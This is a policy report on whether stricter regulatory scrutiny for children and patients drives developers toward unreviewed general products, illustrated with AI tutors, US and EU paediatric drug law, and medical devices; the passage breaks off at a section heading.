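# Does Stricter Review for Vulnerable Users Push AI Developers Away from Them?

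## The claim and what would have to be true for it to hold

Many governments hold products for children, patients and people in distress to stricter standards than products for everyone else. These users have more to lose when a product fails and are often less able to notice the failure. Critics argue that stricter standards can backfire because developers avoid the extra burden by building for the general public instead, which leaves children or patients with a general product that nobody has checked for their use. This report calls the difference in treatment asymmetric scrutiny, a label of convenience that doesn't come from any school of thought. It covers liability and bad publicity as well as formal review.

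A small software firm with the money for one product could build a reading tutor for disabled children or a general chatbot that helps anyone with anything, including reading. Schools will want evidence that the tutor works, and a medical regulator may need to review it before it goes on sale, depending on what the firm claims it does. The firm will also have extra duties in handling the children's data, and one bad answer to a disabled child could make the news. The chatbot brings much less of this, although some of the same children will use it for the same homework. If the firm builds the chatbot, the dispute is over whether the stricter rules protected those children or deprived them of a tutor.

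Disabled students do use general tools. *The Use of Generative AI by Students with Disabilities in Higher Education* draws on a survey of 124 university students with conditions such as dyslexia, ADHD and autism, who mainly used chatbots, especially ChatGPT. NCLD (2026), an American learning disabilities organisation, says research on such use is still emerging, but that most disabled college students consider AI critical to their academic work. But these students are adults, and their heavy use of ChatGPT is not evidence that regulation pushed them to it, since they may simply prefer it.

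### Four steps, any of which can fail

The claim packs four separate statements into one.

1. Burden: the extra review, liability or publicity attaches to the group that a product serves, or to what its maker says it is for, so a general product with the same users escapes it.
2. Exit: because of that burden, developers withdraw the specialised tool or never start on it. Some relabel instead, which means selling much the same product under a description that brings lighter rules.
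3. Displacement: people who would have used the specialised tool move to a general one.
4. Harm: those people end up worse off than they would have been with the specialised tool.

Arguments about AI tend to show that rules burden developers, give a few examples of developers withdrawing, and assume the rest. The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025) has examples of both burden and withdrawal. Some therapy apps blocked users in US states that ban AI therapy, others changed nothing while they waited for legal clarity, and many of the laws left out general chatbots. The usual evidence that users then move to other tools is weaker. In Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* (2026), an account of a workshop at the university's AI institute, the organisers warn that a ban on AI in therapy "may instead push users"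 towards general tools with less tailoring and no regulation. That worry is reasonable, but nobody at the workshop had measured whether this happens.

The steps also need different evidence. Anyone can check the burden by reading the law. Showing exit requires a count of products and an estimate of what the count would have been without the stricter review. Showing displacement requires following the same people, or the same kind of people, from one product to another. Showing harm requires data on outcomes for both products, which is the rarest evidence of the four.

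### Why the burden follows the maker's words

Regulators cannot monitor how every product is used, so many laws sort products by declared purpose, meaning what the maker says the product is for. US device law uses the term "intended use", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* defines as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the label. Officials may infer that intent from advertising, design or the circumstances of sale. A seller's knowledge that people use an article for an unadvertised purpose can also count as evidence. But a firm with a lawfully marketed device does not acquire a new intended use solely because it knows that health professionals use the device that way.

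The firm's marketing can then determine whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews drugs and medical devices, treats its tutor as a device. The FDA's nonbinding guidance *General Wellness* (2026) lists claims to "enhance learning capacity" and to improve concentration as ordinary wellness claims. The agency does not intend to examine whether low-risk products sold on such claims are devices. A claim that a computer game will diagnose or treat autism falls outside this policy. So the firm could sell its tutor as a way to enhance learning capacity and probably hear nothing from the FDA. If it sold the same software as a treatment for dyslexia, it would, by the logic of the autism example, be making a medical device. The FDA adds that coverage by the wellness policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

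There is a case for sorting products this way. A parent who reads "treats dyslexia" may stop looking for other help, whereas seeing a chatbot explain a paragraph gives them no such promise. But a general tool can reach the same child without declaring a particular purpose. EU law has a similar concept, "intended purpose", and the outcome there also depends on the system. *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that AI used for therapy may be subject to a ban, high-risk rules or transparency duties.

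### Two ways for a review to go wrong

A review can approve a bad product (wrongful approval, or a Type I error) or reject a good one (wrongful rejection, or a Type II error). Carpenter and Ting give an example of each in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007). For wrongful approval, they cite Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew in 2004 after a trial showed a doubled rate of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA epidemiologist attributed between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths to it in a controversial memorandum. For wrongful rejection, critics of the FDA cite the late arrival in America of beta-blockers, a class of heart drug. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, estimated that the delay of just one of them caused more than 10,000 deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting find his claim plausible but point out that he had no rigorous statistical method and that they knew of no replication.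 Estimates of deaths from wrongful rejection often have such weaknesses because death certificates don't record that a patient lacked a drug that wasn't on sale.

Regulators hear far more about wrongful approvals than about failures to approve. FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt told senators in 1974 that hearings to criticise an approval had been too frequent to count over the previous ten years, and that the agency could not find a single hearing on a failure to approve. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), the political scientist David Seidman attributes this imbalance to the visibility of the victims. Families can testify about a drug that hurt someone, but the people a missing drug would have helped are a statistical group, and usually do not know they belong to it. Similarly, he says, a country will spend much more to rescue one trapped miner than it spends, per life saved,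 on safer mines.

Drug regulators also face pressure to approve. Seidman notes that congressional interest helped at least one drug, L-dopa, get approved. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, told the same senators that the industry's push for approvals was a thousand times stronger than anything consumer groups could muster. Carpenter and Ting observe that patients with a named disease can organise to demand faster approval. Children who might have learned to read with an AI tutor that nobody built would find it hard to do the same.

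A firm can also abandon a good product without any regulator rejecting it. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does. At each stage it can run another test, submit the product or give up, depending on what it thinks the regulator will probably do. The model predicts that wrongful rejections will fall mostly on small firms when testing is short, and that the pattern reverses when testing is long. Carpenter and Ting found support in FDA records for their predictions about wrongful approvals, but they did not test the ones about wrongful rejections. Exits are hard to count because a firm that gives up early leaves no refusal on file.

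How strict a review should be depends on the user's situation. The usual trial standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculate what chance would minimise the expected harm to patients. They get 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, and 1.2% for prostate cancer, a stricter limit than current practice. They therefore think it makes little sense to call the agency too cautious or too lax across the board. The users who most need protection from a bad product can also be the ones who lose most by having no product.

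### Peltzman and the 1962 drug law

The economic version of the complaint goes back to a 1973 study by Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist. Congress had tightened US drug law in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market, but about 20,000 Americans took it under a loose exemption for drug testing. Manufacturers already had to submit evidence that a drug was safe, and the new law also required them to prove in well-controlled trials that it worked. Seidman reports that one company filed 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and slightly more than 72,000 for an anaesthetic ten years later.

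Peltzman estimated that the law cut the number of wholly new drugs from 41 a year to 16. That drop alone proves little, because the law was meant to keep useless drugs out, so he also looked at sales. If doctors before 1962 had been buying worthless new drugs because of exaggerated claims, demand should have fallen as they learned that the drugs didn't work. He compared demand for new drugs just after launch with demand four years later, found little difference, and concluded that there had been little waste for the law to remove. Seidman summarizes the benefit as about $100 million a year, against losses of $300–400 million from fewer drugs and less information and another $50 million from weaker competition. Peltzman likened the net loss to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases, and Mulligan (2021) repeats the comparison with approval in *Peltzman Revisited*.

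At Senate hearings in early 1973, FDA officials criticized Peltzman's work. They said that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, which his model already allowed for, and that the number of really important drugs had held steady for 22 years. He later replied that the FDA's test of importance was highly subjective. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, demanded that Peltzman name one valuable drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, declined. Nelson made a better point about the method, saying that doctors keep prescribing some drugs that experts think they should hardly use. If that is common, steady sales are weak evidence that a drug works. Peltzman's estimate depends on that evidence, and the hearings did not resolve the objection.

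Wardell then compared actual drugs in Britain and the United States, which Peltzman had not done. Britain had more drugs and got them sooner, with little sign of greater harm. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drugs bureau withdrew the agency's earlier assurance that Americans were missing nothing. Wardell wanted to keep regulation, but to release drugs earlier and monitor them more closely after sale. An economist working for a later government review panel thought the available evidence was not enough to determine the law's overall effect on consumers.

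Even if Peltzman was right, his work supports only part of the claim about asymmetric scrutiny. The 1962 law covered all new drugs alike. His figures provide evidence of exit and, less clearly, of harm, but they include no unreviewed alternative that patients could move to. Mulligan, an admirer of Peltzman, argues that any accounting of FDA rules is incomplete if it omits substitutes the agency doesn't control. He cites the 2010 replacement of the opioid OxyContin with a harder-to-crush version. Several studies concluded that many users then moved to heroin and later to illicit fentanyl, and the deaths that followed far outnumbered any the change prevented. He also cites a 1981 finding that licensing rules which reduced the supply of electricians were associated with more accidental electrocutions, apparently because people did their own wiring. The OxyContin users were partly dependent on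 the drug, and the electrician result is a correlation, but both cases show that displacement to something worse is a real possibility.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. Score the benefit of a reading tool to one child, with zero for having no tool at all. Let b_u be the benefit of a specialised tutor that nobody has reviewed, b_r the benefit of one that has passed review, and b_g the benefit of the general chatbot. Let q be the chance that the tutor survives review, counting as failures the makers who never apply. If every child without a tutor turns to the chatbot, review helps when

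q·b_r + (1 − q)·b_g > b_u

and, provided that b_r is larger than b_g, this is the same as

q > (b_u − b_g) / (b_r − b_g).

If b_u = 4, b_r = 10 and b_g = 1, q must exceed 3/9, or one third, so review does good on average even if well over half of the tutors disappear. If the chatbot instead does harm, with b_g = −5, the threshold rises to 9/15, or 0.6, even though nothing about the tutor or the reviewer has changed. Drug researchers also account for the alternatives in their models. In one that UCLA Anderson Review describes, the right strictness for a new drug depends partly on the alternatives patients already have.

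The threshold also depends on what children without a tutor use instead. If they use nothing, the fallback is zero and the threshold is 0.4, whatever the chatbot is like. If half use the harmful chatbot and half use nothing, it is 0.52. If they use the mildly helpful chatbot, the threshold is below 0.4, because the chatbot partly makes up for the missing tutor. Children who would have chosen the chatbot anyway do not affect the threshold and only reduce the number of people with something at stake.

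It also matters which tutors leave. If seven tutors in ten are good, worth 10 to a child, and three are bad, worth −10, the average is 4, the value used for b_u. A perfect reviewer who deterred no good makers would remove only the three bad tutors, leaving q = 0.7, and children would be better off even with the harmful chatbot as the fallback (an average of 5.5 against 4). If the cost of review also drove out one good maker in seven, q would fall to 0.6, the break-even point. An observer would then see that four tutors in ten had left the market, though three of those four were bad. With the mildly helpful chatbot as the fallback, just over half of the good makers could leave before review did net harm.

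### Other reasons why specialised tools disappear

The same market gap can have causes that have little or nothing to do with uneven review, so each case has to be checked against the following alternatives.

| Rival explanation | How it produces the same facts | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Small market | Too few buyers to repay development | Specialised tools are just as scarce where review is light |
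| Ordinary product liability | Firms fear lawsuits that any maker could face | Firms leave after claims or insurance problems, with no special rule in force |
| Technical difficulty | The product does not work well enough for the group | Developers fail in their own trials, or never get past the laboratory |
| Weak demand | Users like the general tool better, or nobody will pay | Use was falling before the rule, or the general tool wins where both are on sale |
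| Deserved exit | The product was unsafe or useless | It had poor results, and sound competitors stayed |

Of these causes, a small market is the hardest to separate from review, because much of the cost of review is fixed. A hypothetical $2 million review would cost 20 cents per user for a product with ten million users and $200 per user for one with ten thousand. Identical rules can therefore make only the small group's product unviable. *Toward Patient-Centered Drug Approval for Treatment of Rare Diseases* makes this argument about drug trials: requiring trials large enough to reach a set statistical power particularly discourages drugs for diseases that few people have. In such a case, both the small market and the review are to blame.

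The best evidence comes from comparing a place where the rule changes with a similar place where it stays the same. Peltzman also made a version of this comparison, and found that new drugs in the United States fell by 54% relative to Britain. This method accounts reasonably well for technical difficulty, which countries share, but less well for demand, which may differ between them. It does little to show whether a product deserved to leave the market, because that depends on how good the product was, and a product stops producing results once it leaves. Often there were few results to begin with. According to Stanford HAI, many AI tools built specifically for mental health lack validated outcomes, so even b_u, the value of the product supposedly lost, is a guess.

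## Medicines for children in the United States and Europe

Medicines have the longest record of the problem. Under the 1962 American drug law, many makers proved only that a new drug worked in adults. Doctors went on giving the same drugs to children, because US law allows off-label use, which means prescribing an approved drug for a patient group or condition that the approval does not cover. The maker may not promote off-label use but still earns money from the sales. Burden, exit and displacement, the first three steps of the claim, all have a counterpart here. Unlike in the case of the reading tutor, children were given the same drug that adults took, at a dose somebody had to guess.

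### Poisoned medicines and the "orphaning clause"

Children's deaths led to much of American drug law. In 1901 more than a dozen children died from tainted diphtheria antitoxin, and the following year Congress brought vaccines and similar products under federal control. In 1937 a manufacturer made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antimicrobial drug, for young children and others who could not swallow pills. It tested the mixture's taste and appearance but not its safety, and the liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze. More than 30 children died, according to *Safe and Effective Medicines for Children* (2012), a review of paediatric drug studies by the Institute of Medicine, an American scientific advisory body. A 1938 law required makers to submit evidence of safety before sale. Strict review exists to prevent cases like this one, in which a maker adapted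 a drug for children and sold it without a regulator reviewing it.

The 1962 law required companies to run trials only for the uses they wanted on the label. Many ran them in adults and covered children in one sentence of the package insert, the leaflet with the official prescribing information. *"Therapeutic Orphans" and the Package Insert*, an article in the journal *Pediatrics*, calls this sentence the "orphaning clause". A typical clause warned that the drug was "not to be used in children" because clinical studies had been insufficient, but paediatricians prescribed such drugs every day.

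Harry Shirkey, who chaired the American Academy of Pediatrics' committee on drugs, named the problem when he called children "therapeutic orphans" at a conference in 1963 and in print in 1968. *Therapeutic Orphans*, a summary by the German bioethics centre DRZE, quotes him calling it an "unfortunate twist of fate" that the call for more testing had led to drugs with a clause excluding children. By 1972 he was angrier, and asked whether Congress, in 1938 and 1962, had meant to single out infants and children for neglect, as the historian Cynthia Connolly recounts in *Creating the "Therapeutic Orphan"*.

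The standard of proof Congress set in 1962 was the same for every age. Children were left out because a company had to prove only the uses it claimed, so it could claim a use in adults, prove that use, and sell the drug to everyone. Federal research rules of 1983, however, gave child volunteers extra protection, including a requirement for their parents' permission. Companies usually begin by measuring how healthy adults absorb and break down a drug, and the rules allow the same study in healthy children only in limited circumstances. Paediatric trials were therefore harder to run than adult ones, and a company lost little by skipping them.

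### Counting the drugs and the harm

The best-known figures on this gap come from counts of labels. The Institute of Medicine collected them from a 1999 review and from FDA data.

| Period | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 78% | Drugs in the *Physicians' Desk Reference* without sufficient labelling for children |
| 1984–1989 | 80% | Newly approved active ingredients without labelling for children |
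| 1991 | 81% | Drugs in the *Physicians' Desk Reference* with a disclaimer or age restriction |
| 1991 | 44% | New active ingredients of potential use to children, with no labelling for them at approval |
| 1991–1994 | 71% | All new active ingredients without labelling for children |

The 78% is a share of the entries in a reference book for American doctors, though people often quote it as the share of children's prescriptions that were off-label. It includes drugs no child needs, such as those for prostate cancer, and gives a little-used drug the same weight as a common antibiotic. The 44% is more useful because it leaves out drugs with no obvious use in children. By 1996, only 37% of drugs with a likely use in children had any labelling for them when the FDA approved the drugs, so the gap was not closing on its own.

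Actual prescribing is harder to count. *Pediatric Drug Studies*, an article from the 1990s, describes an FDA survey that identified the ten drugs without paediatric labelling that were prescribed most often to children in 1994. Doctors had prescribed them to children more than five million times. The Institute of Medicine's committee could not work out how much off-label use there was overall. It also noted that a lack of paediatric labelling doesn't prove a lack of evidence, since government agencies and charities sometimes run good trials whose results are never added to the label.

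Guessing the dose did kill some children. Robert Ward, who later chaired the Academy's drug committee, cites newborn babies who died in the 1960s after treatment with the antibiotic chloramphenicol. Their livers were too immature to break it down, so the drug could build up in their bodies even when the dose was reduced for their size. In 1982, sixteen premature infants died from breathing failure linked to benzyl alcohol, a preservative in their intravenous fluids and diluted medicines. Adults and older children tolerated it, so doctors had no warning of the danger to infants.

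A guessed dose can also be too low. The FDA approved gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, in 1993 and in 1999 requested studies in children. The studies showed that children under five needed higher doses than expected. Until then, doctors who scaled down doses from older patients were probably undertreating the youngest children.

### A reward and a duty

The FDA first tried to solve this with labels. From 1979, every prescription label needed a subsection on use in children. If the agency had not approved the drug for children, the label had to state that its safety and effectiveness in them had not been established, but the rule did not require companies to do any studies. In 1994 the FDA asked manufacturers to search existing data and apply for better labels. It also let companies rely on adult trials, with added data on dose and safety in children, if the disease and the drug's effects were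 similar enough in adults and children.

The response was poor. Companies submitted applications for about 430 of the thousands of products on the market. About three quarters of the applications did not significantly improve the information, and over half asked only to add the disclaimer. Between 1991 and 1996, companies also promised the agency 71 studies in children after approval but completed 11 of them.

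Congress then tried money. A law of 1997, which it renewed in 2002 as the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act, works like this:

1. The FDA sends a company a formal written request for particular studies in children.
2. The company can decline. If it accepts, it runs the studies and submits the results.
3. If the work meets the terms of the request, the company gets six more months of exclusivity on top of any patent or other protection the drug still has. Exclusivity is time on the market without generic copies. The company earns it for doing the studies, even if they show that the drug doesn't work in children.
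4. The extension covers every product with the same active ingredient, including those that only adults use.

The fourth step provides the financial reward. For a drug that sells $1 billion a year to adults, six months of exclusivity protects up to $500 million in sales. The Institute of Medicine reports net returns in the hundreds of millions of dollars for drugs with a lucrative adult market. The size of the reward depends on adult sales, not on how badly children need the information. A company had a strong financial incentive to study a blockbuster for high blood pressure, which is rare in childhood, and none to study a cheap old antibiotic that every hospital nursery used. Still, the reward led companies to complete studies. By October 2011 the FDA had issued more than 330 requests, nearly half of them in the first two years, and had granted exclusivity for 174 active ingredients.

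The duty to study medicines in children took longer to establish than the reward for doing so. In 1998 the FDA issued the Pediatric Rule, which required studies in children when a company applied to market a new active ingredient, or a new use, form, dosing schedule or route of administration. Opponents sued in 2000, and in 2002 a federal court ruled that the agency had exceeded its powers. Congress wrote the rule's main features into law in 2003 as the Pediatric Research Equity Act. The FDA can waive the studies or defer them until after approval. It can require them only for the use named in the application, whereas a written request under the reward scheme can also cover other uses.

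The duty reverses asymmetric scrutiny because it falls on companies selling a drug for adults, on the assumption that children may take it whatever its maker intends. The FDA could in theory have stopped children from getting drugs that nobody had tested on them, but many would then have gone without treatment while they waited for the trials. The 2003 law instead keeps these drugs available and requires their makers to study the effects in children.

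### What the studies found, and what they left out

From July 1998 to October 2011, the two programmes led to more than 425 label changes, over 380 of which included information from new studies in children. The total has since passed 900, by the FDA's count.

The information added by label changes varies widely. Studies of a rapid-acting insulin supported its use from the age of four. Trials of omalizumab, an asthma drug already approved from the age of 12, found modest benefit in children of 6 to 11, but the new label advised against using it at that age because of the risks of severe allergic reaction and cancer seen in older patients. A study of a hepatitis C treatment found that it slowed children's growth. Doctors could not have predicted these results from the adult studies. The committee also criticised many of the paediatric studies. Some had too few children to show anything, and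 some tested whether a drug worked without first finding the right dose. The committee's task did not include assessing whether doctors had changed their prescribing or whether children were healthier, so the large number of label changes shows that information improved but not how this affected children.

Three kinds of medicine stayed mostly outside both programmes. Makers of old drugs with no patent left cannot earn the reward, and they rarely file the new applications that would trigger the duty. Drugs for newborns are the second kind, because newborns are hard to study and many of the drugs that doctors commonly give to sick and premature babies are old ones. The third is orphan drugs, which have a special FDA designation for rare diseases. Congress provides other incentives for these drugs and exempts them from the 2003 duty, apart from certain cancer drugs.

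Orphan uses, though exempt, are labelled for children more often than other uses. Kakkilaya, Shahzad and Bourgeois (2024), in *FDA Approval of Orphan Drug Indications for Pediatric Patients, 2011-2023*, examined all 553 new drugs that the FDA's main drug centre approved in those years, which had 918 approved uses. About a third of the drugs (187) had at least one use labelled for children. Of all approved uses, 25.2% were labelled for children, with 33.4% for orphan uses and 18.7% for the rest. The share rose significantly over the period for orphan uses but not for the others.

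Rare diseases often begin in childhood, so companies that develop drugs for them are more likely to have children as their main customers. That probably explains most of the difference, so the figures can't show what would happen if Congress ended the exemption. The FDA has reported that as many as 36% of the rare-disease drugs relevant to children reach the market without complete information on their use in children. The 18.7% is also hard to interpret because it includes drugs for diseases that children do not get.

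Kakkilaya and colleagues also recorded which programme each label came under. Of the 95 non-orphan uses with paediatric labelling, 71 came under the duty alone, one under the reward alone, nine under both and 14 under neither. Of the 136 orphan uses, 78 came under neither. So for new drugs outside rare disease, most paediatric labelling has come under the duty and very little under the reward. The reward probably mattered more in its early years, when the FDA could offer it for popular drugs already on the market.

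Companies have been slow to complete the studies in children that the FDA requires. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed 552 new drugs from the same 13 years. The FDA required studies in children for 179 of them. After excluding 13 drugs that later left the market, the researchers tracked 338 required studies to the end of 2024, when 222 were due. Companies had finished 24.3% of the due studies by the original deadline and 55.0% in all. More than half of the due studies had received extra time, averaging 2.9 years. Ten years after approval, when 92% of the studies should have been complete, an estimated 59.5% were.

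Labels were also slow to change. Of the 117 drugs with studies due, 64 (54.7%) had new paediatric information on their labels. Of these, 45 gained approval for children, 12 gained a wider age range, and seven gained a statement that safety or benefit was lacking. New approvals took 5.7 years on average and the negative statements took 8.3, so the information that would stop a doctor from using a drug came later. The second average is based on only seven drugs, but the difference was statistically significant.

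The reasons for the delays are less clear, because the FDA publishes only vague explanations for its extensions. Part of the cause must be that the trials are difficult. Researchers plan about six years for them, compared with two or three for similar studies in adults, yet the adult studies are still more likely to finish on time. Off-label use also makes it harder to enroll children, because parents have less reason to enter a child in a trial where the child might get a placebo if a doctor can simply prescribe the drug. Weak enforcement may also contribute. When McGonigle and colleagues wrote, the FDA could send a late company a letter only after the final deadline had passed, and the law barred it from imposing the fines it could use for overdue adult studies. Bills in 2023 and 2024 to allow those fines did not pass.

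### The law in 2026

The United States has a third measure for children with rare diseases. Since 2012, a company that wins approval for a drug for a rare childhood disease can receive a priority review voucher. BioSpace's *Rare Pediatric Disease Vouchers Reauthorized, PBM Reform Funded* explains that the company can use the voucher to have the FDA review a different drug in about six months instead of the usual twelve. It can instead sell the voucher to another company. Much like the exclusivity scheme, the voucher pays for drug research for children out of the profits of a more lucrative product.

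The programme lapsed in December 2024. Congress revived it on 3 February 2026 in a spending law that included the Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act, and it now runs to the end of September 2029. Fierce Pharma's *FDA's rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill* (2026) counts 63 vouchers for 47 diseases since the programme began. By March the FDA had issued the first voucher for a drug approved after the lapse, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Grants First Voucher Under Restored Pediatric Disease Program* (2026). It is unclear whether vouchers lead companies to make drugs they would not have made anyway. In Kakkilaya and colleagues' data, 36 of the 136 paediatric orphan uses had a voucher, and more than twice as many had no programme at all. The law requires Congress's audit office to study the programme's effectiveness, according to the law firm Akin's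 *Congress rallies to extend rare pediatric disease priority review voucher program* (2026).

The same spending law also lets the FDA require studies in children of certain cancer drugs used in combination, and it narrows the monopoly that an orphan drug receives. Under the court ruling in *Catalyst v. Becerra*, the first orphan drug for a rare disease could block rivals for the whole disease, even if the FDA had approved it for only some patients. The case involved two versions of one drug for a rare muscle disorder, one approved for adults and the other for children. The monopoly now covers only the approved use (JD Supra, *Congress Reauthorizes the Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program*, 2026), so an adult approval no longer blocks a rival's version for children.

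Europe adopted its own combination of rewards and requirements in 2006. A company that wants to market a new medicine must agree a paediatric investigation plan with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), and its application must include the results of the planned studies unless the agency has waived or deferred them. The Institute of Medicine preferred Europe's early planning to the American system, in which planning began too late to have studies ready once there was enough evidence from adults.

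A reform of all EU medicines law will replace the 2006 rules. The European Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026, and the two new laws appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), from a European network of paediatric researchers, the laws enter into force on 23 December and most of their provisions begin to apply in December 2028. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), the February compromise text, sets out the details for children, and DG SANTE's *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), from the Commission's health department, lists the main ones.

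The most important change concerns waivers. A company could previously avoid paediatric studies if the disease its drug treats occurs only in adults. Lung cancer is an example. But a lung cancer drug may act on a molecular target that also drives a tumour in children, and oncologists have long complained that nobody had to find out. Under the compromise text a company cannot get the waiver if science shows that the drug's mechanism is relevant to a different childhood disease in the same therapeutic area. This moves the test away from declared purpose and towards what the product does. Other changes deal with timing and openness:

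- For new mechanisms and other justified cases, a company may file an initial plan and fill it in as evidence arrives.
- A deferral may last no more than five years. The EMA can extend it by up to the same length again, so ten years' delay remains possible.
- A company that abandons a plan must give its reasons, and the EMA will publish them.
- Every year the EMA will name companies that failed in their paediatric obligations.
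- Companies that complete a plan for an orphan medicine will qualify for the same six-month patent extension as others.

The publication rules address a complaint that McGonigle and colleagues make about the United States, where outsiders cannot tell why a study is late or why the FDA released a company from it. The reform also has a drawback, since it removes the EMA's separate Paediatric Committee and gives its work to the general medicines committee and its working parties. EPTRI welcomes the new waiver test and the flexible plans but fears the loss of permanent paediatric expertise.

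### How much was stricter proof?

Shirkey blamed the demand for proof, and the timing fits, since the disclaimers spread after 1962. But the oldest figure in the Institute of Medicine's collection is from 1973, so it can't be used to measure how much worse things had become since the law. The earlier information was also unreliable, and some of the advice on children that was lost after 1962 had no evidence behind it. At the FDA's request, more than 180 experts reviewed the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962. They found that 12% were effective for everything their makers claimed and 60% were ineffective for at least one claim.

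Two later changes come closer to an experiment. In 1994 the FDA lowered the standard of proof for children by accepting adult trials in suitable cases, but it offered no financial incentive. Most companies did nothing or asked for a disclaimer. Companies began doing studies in large numbers after Congress offered a financial incentive in 1997, though the standard stayed the same. If the standard had been the main obstacle, the 1994 change should have prompted more companies to act. The comparison is imperfect because the 1994 rule asked mostly for a search of old data, while the 1997 law asked for new trials. Still, the 1994 rule made it easier to get a drug labelled for children, and few companies used it.

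Testing medicines in children offered drug companies little profit. Children make up about a quarter of the American population and are mostly healthy. Even asthma, a common childhood illness, affects three adults for every child. A trial in children needs fewer patients, but its fixed costs are much the same and it needs more hospitals to find enough patients. Sometimes the company must also develop a new liquid or smaller tablet for children too young to swallow pills.

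Off-label use further reduced what a company could gain from testing a drug in children. In an invented example, a drug already earns $30 million a year from off-label use in children and has five years of patent life left. A paediatric trial would cost $20 million, and a proper label would raise sales for children by a tenth, or $3 million a year. The company would spend $20 million to earn $15 million, so it would decline, although sales for children would total $150 million over those five years. If it could not sell the drug for children without the trial, it would run the trial. It would also do so if the drug earned another $400 million a year from adults, because the six-month reward would then be worth about $200 million, even with the same price and number of children.

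The rare-disease figures also support this. Orphan drugs face the same legal demand for substantial evidence as other drugs, and their makers have no general duty to study children, yet they have paediatric labels more often. Where children are a large share of the customers, companies will meet the standard without being required to study them. Stricter proof therefore created a burden, which most companies avoided because paediatric labels would have added little to their earnings.

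The effect of lawsuits is harder to judge. A company can point to a disclaimer in court, so it has a reason to print one even when the drug is probably safe. But in explaining the shortage, the Institute of Medicine cited money first, then recruitment, formulations and research ethics, and did not mention liability. Fear of being sued may have affected how companies worded labels more than whether they ran trials.

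### Did children need the studies?

Klaus Rose, a physician who worked on children's medicines in the drug industry and became a leading critic of the paediatric laws, thinks the whole story is overstated. In his view, the makers' warnings were legal precautions that Shirkey mistook for evidence that children were being denied good treatment. Pharmacy Times' *Have children truly ever been therapeutic orphans* makes a similar point about Shirkey's evidence, which was the warnings on labels since 1962, and traces the phrase from him to the Academy, the FDA, American law and finally EU law. Rose accepts that drugs can behave very differently in newborns. He objects mainly to a legal definition of childhood that runs to the eighteenth birthday. He argues that a 16-year-old's body handles most drugs as an adult's does, so a separate trial to prove that the drug works wastes money and may give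 sick teenagers a placebo when doctors already know the drug works.

Rose is right that a label is poor evidence of harm, and the American figures give his complaint about teenagers some support. Of the 338 required studies that McGonigle and colleagues tracked, 79.3% included adolescents, and about half mainly tested efficacy. Only 15.7% were studies of dose and drug levels in the body, which are shorter and far more often completed. A regulator who accepted Rose's argument would require more of these studies and fewer full trials, at least for patients aged about 12 and older. American rules have allowed this use of adult data since 1994.

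The study results are the best reply to Rose. The Institute of Medicine's committee concluded that the studies sometimes confirm what doctors assumed and sometimes overturn it. The gabapentin doses, the omalizumab warning and the growth effects of the hepatitis treatment were all surprises. Of the 64 drugs with new paediatric information in McGonigle and colleagues' group, 57 received wider approval and seven received a warning. Someone who agrees with Rose can read this as a sign that adult results usually carry over to children. A paediatrician can answer that nobody knew beforehand which seven would need a warning, and that roughly one drug in nine is a lot if the alternative is to give the drugs to children without studying them first.

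Most of the surprises were in younger children. The omalizumab warning applies to children aged 6 to 11, and the gabapentin finding to those under five. The deaths from chloramphenicol and benzyl alcohol were among newborns. Yet only 18.3% of the required studies included newborns, although even Rose accepts that adult data are a poor guide for that age group.

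## Medical devices for children

When a drug has no children's dose, a doctor can give a child less of the adult drug. Devices are harder to scale down. A stent, the mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open, comes in fixed sizes, and the smallest may still be too big for a newborn's artery. Children also outgrow implants. Doctors often adapt adult devices for children, but sometimes none fits and the alternative is surgery.

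The United States and the EU have treated the problem in nearly opposite ways. Congress created a lighter review for devices that treat rare conditions in 1990, and later let companies profit from children's devices approved that way. The EU tightened its rules for medical devices in 2021 and made no exception for children's devices.

### American review and the humanitarian exemption

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple products such as bandages, and most of them need no review before sale. For most class II devices, the maker files an application called a 510(k) to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III covers devices that keep people alive or could seriously injure them, such as pacemakers and heart valves. These usually need premarket approval, which requires the maker to give reasonable assurance,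 normally from clinical trials, that the device is safe and works.

Some conditions are too rare for such a trial. The humanitarian device exemption covers devices for conditions that affect no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States. The maker must show that the device poses no unreasonable risk and that its probable benefit outweighs the risk, but does not have to prove that it works. The exemption applies only if no comparable approved device is available, and a hospital committee normally has to approve the device's use. In return for the lower standard of proof, the law generally lets the maker charge only enough to recover its costs. Since 2007, makers of devices for children have been allowed to profit on a limited number of devices each year.

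Congress has done less about the adult devices that doctors use on children. Since 2007, a company applying for approval has had to describe any group of children with the disease the device is meant for, and say how many there are, but only if the information is "readily available". Companies have no general duty to study devices in children like the one for medicines, and they earn no extra exclusivity for doing so.

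### Why counting to 21 flatters the figures

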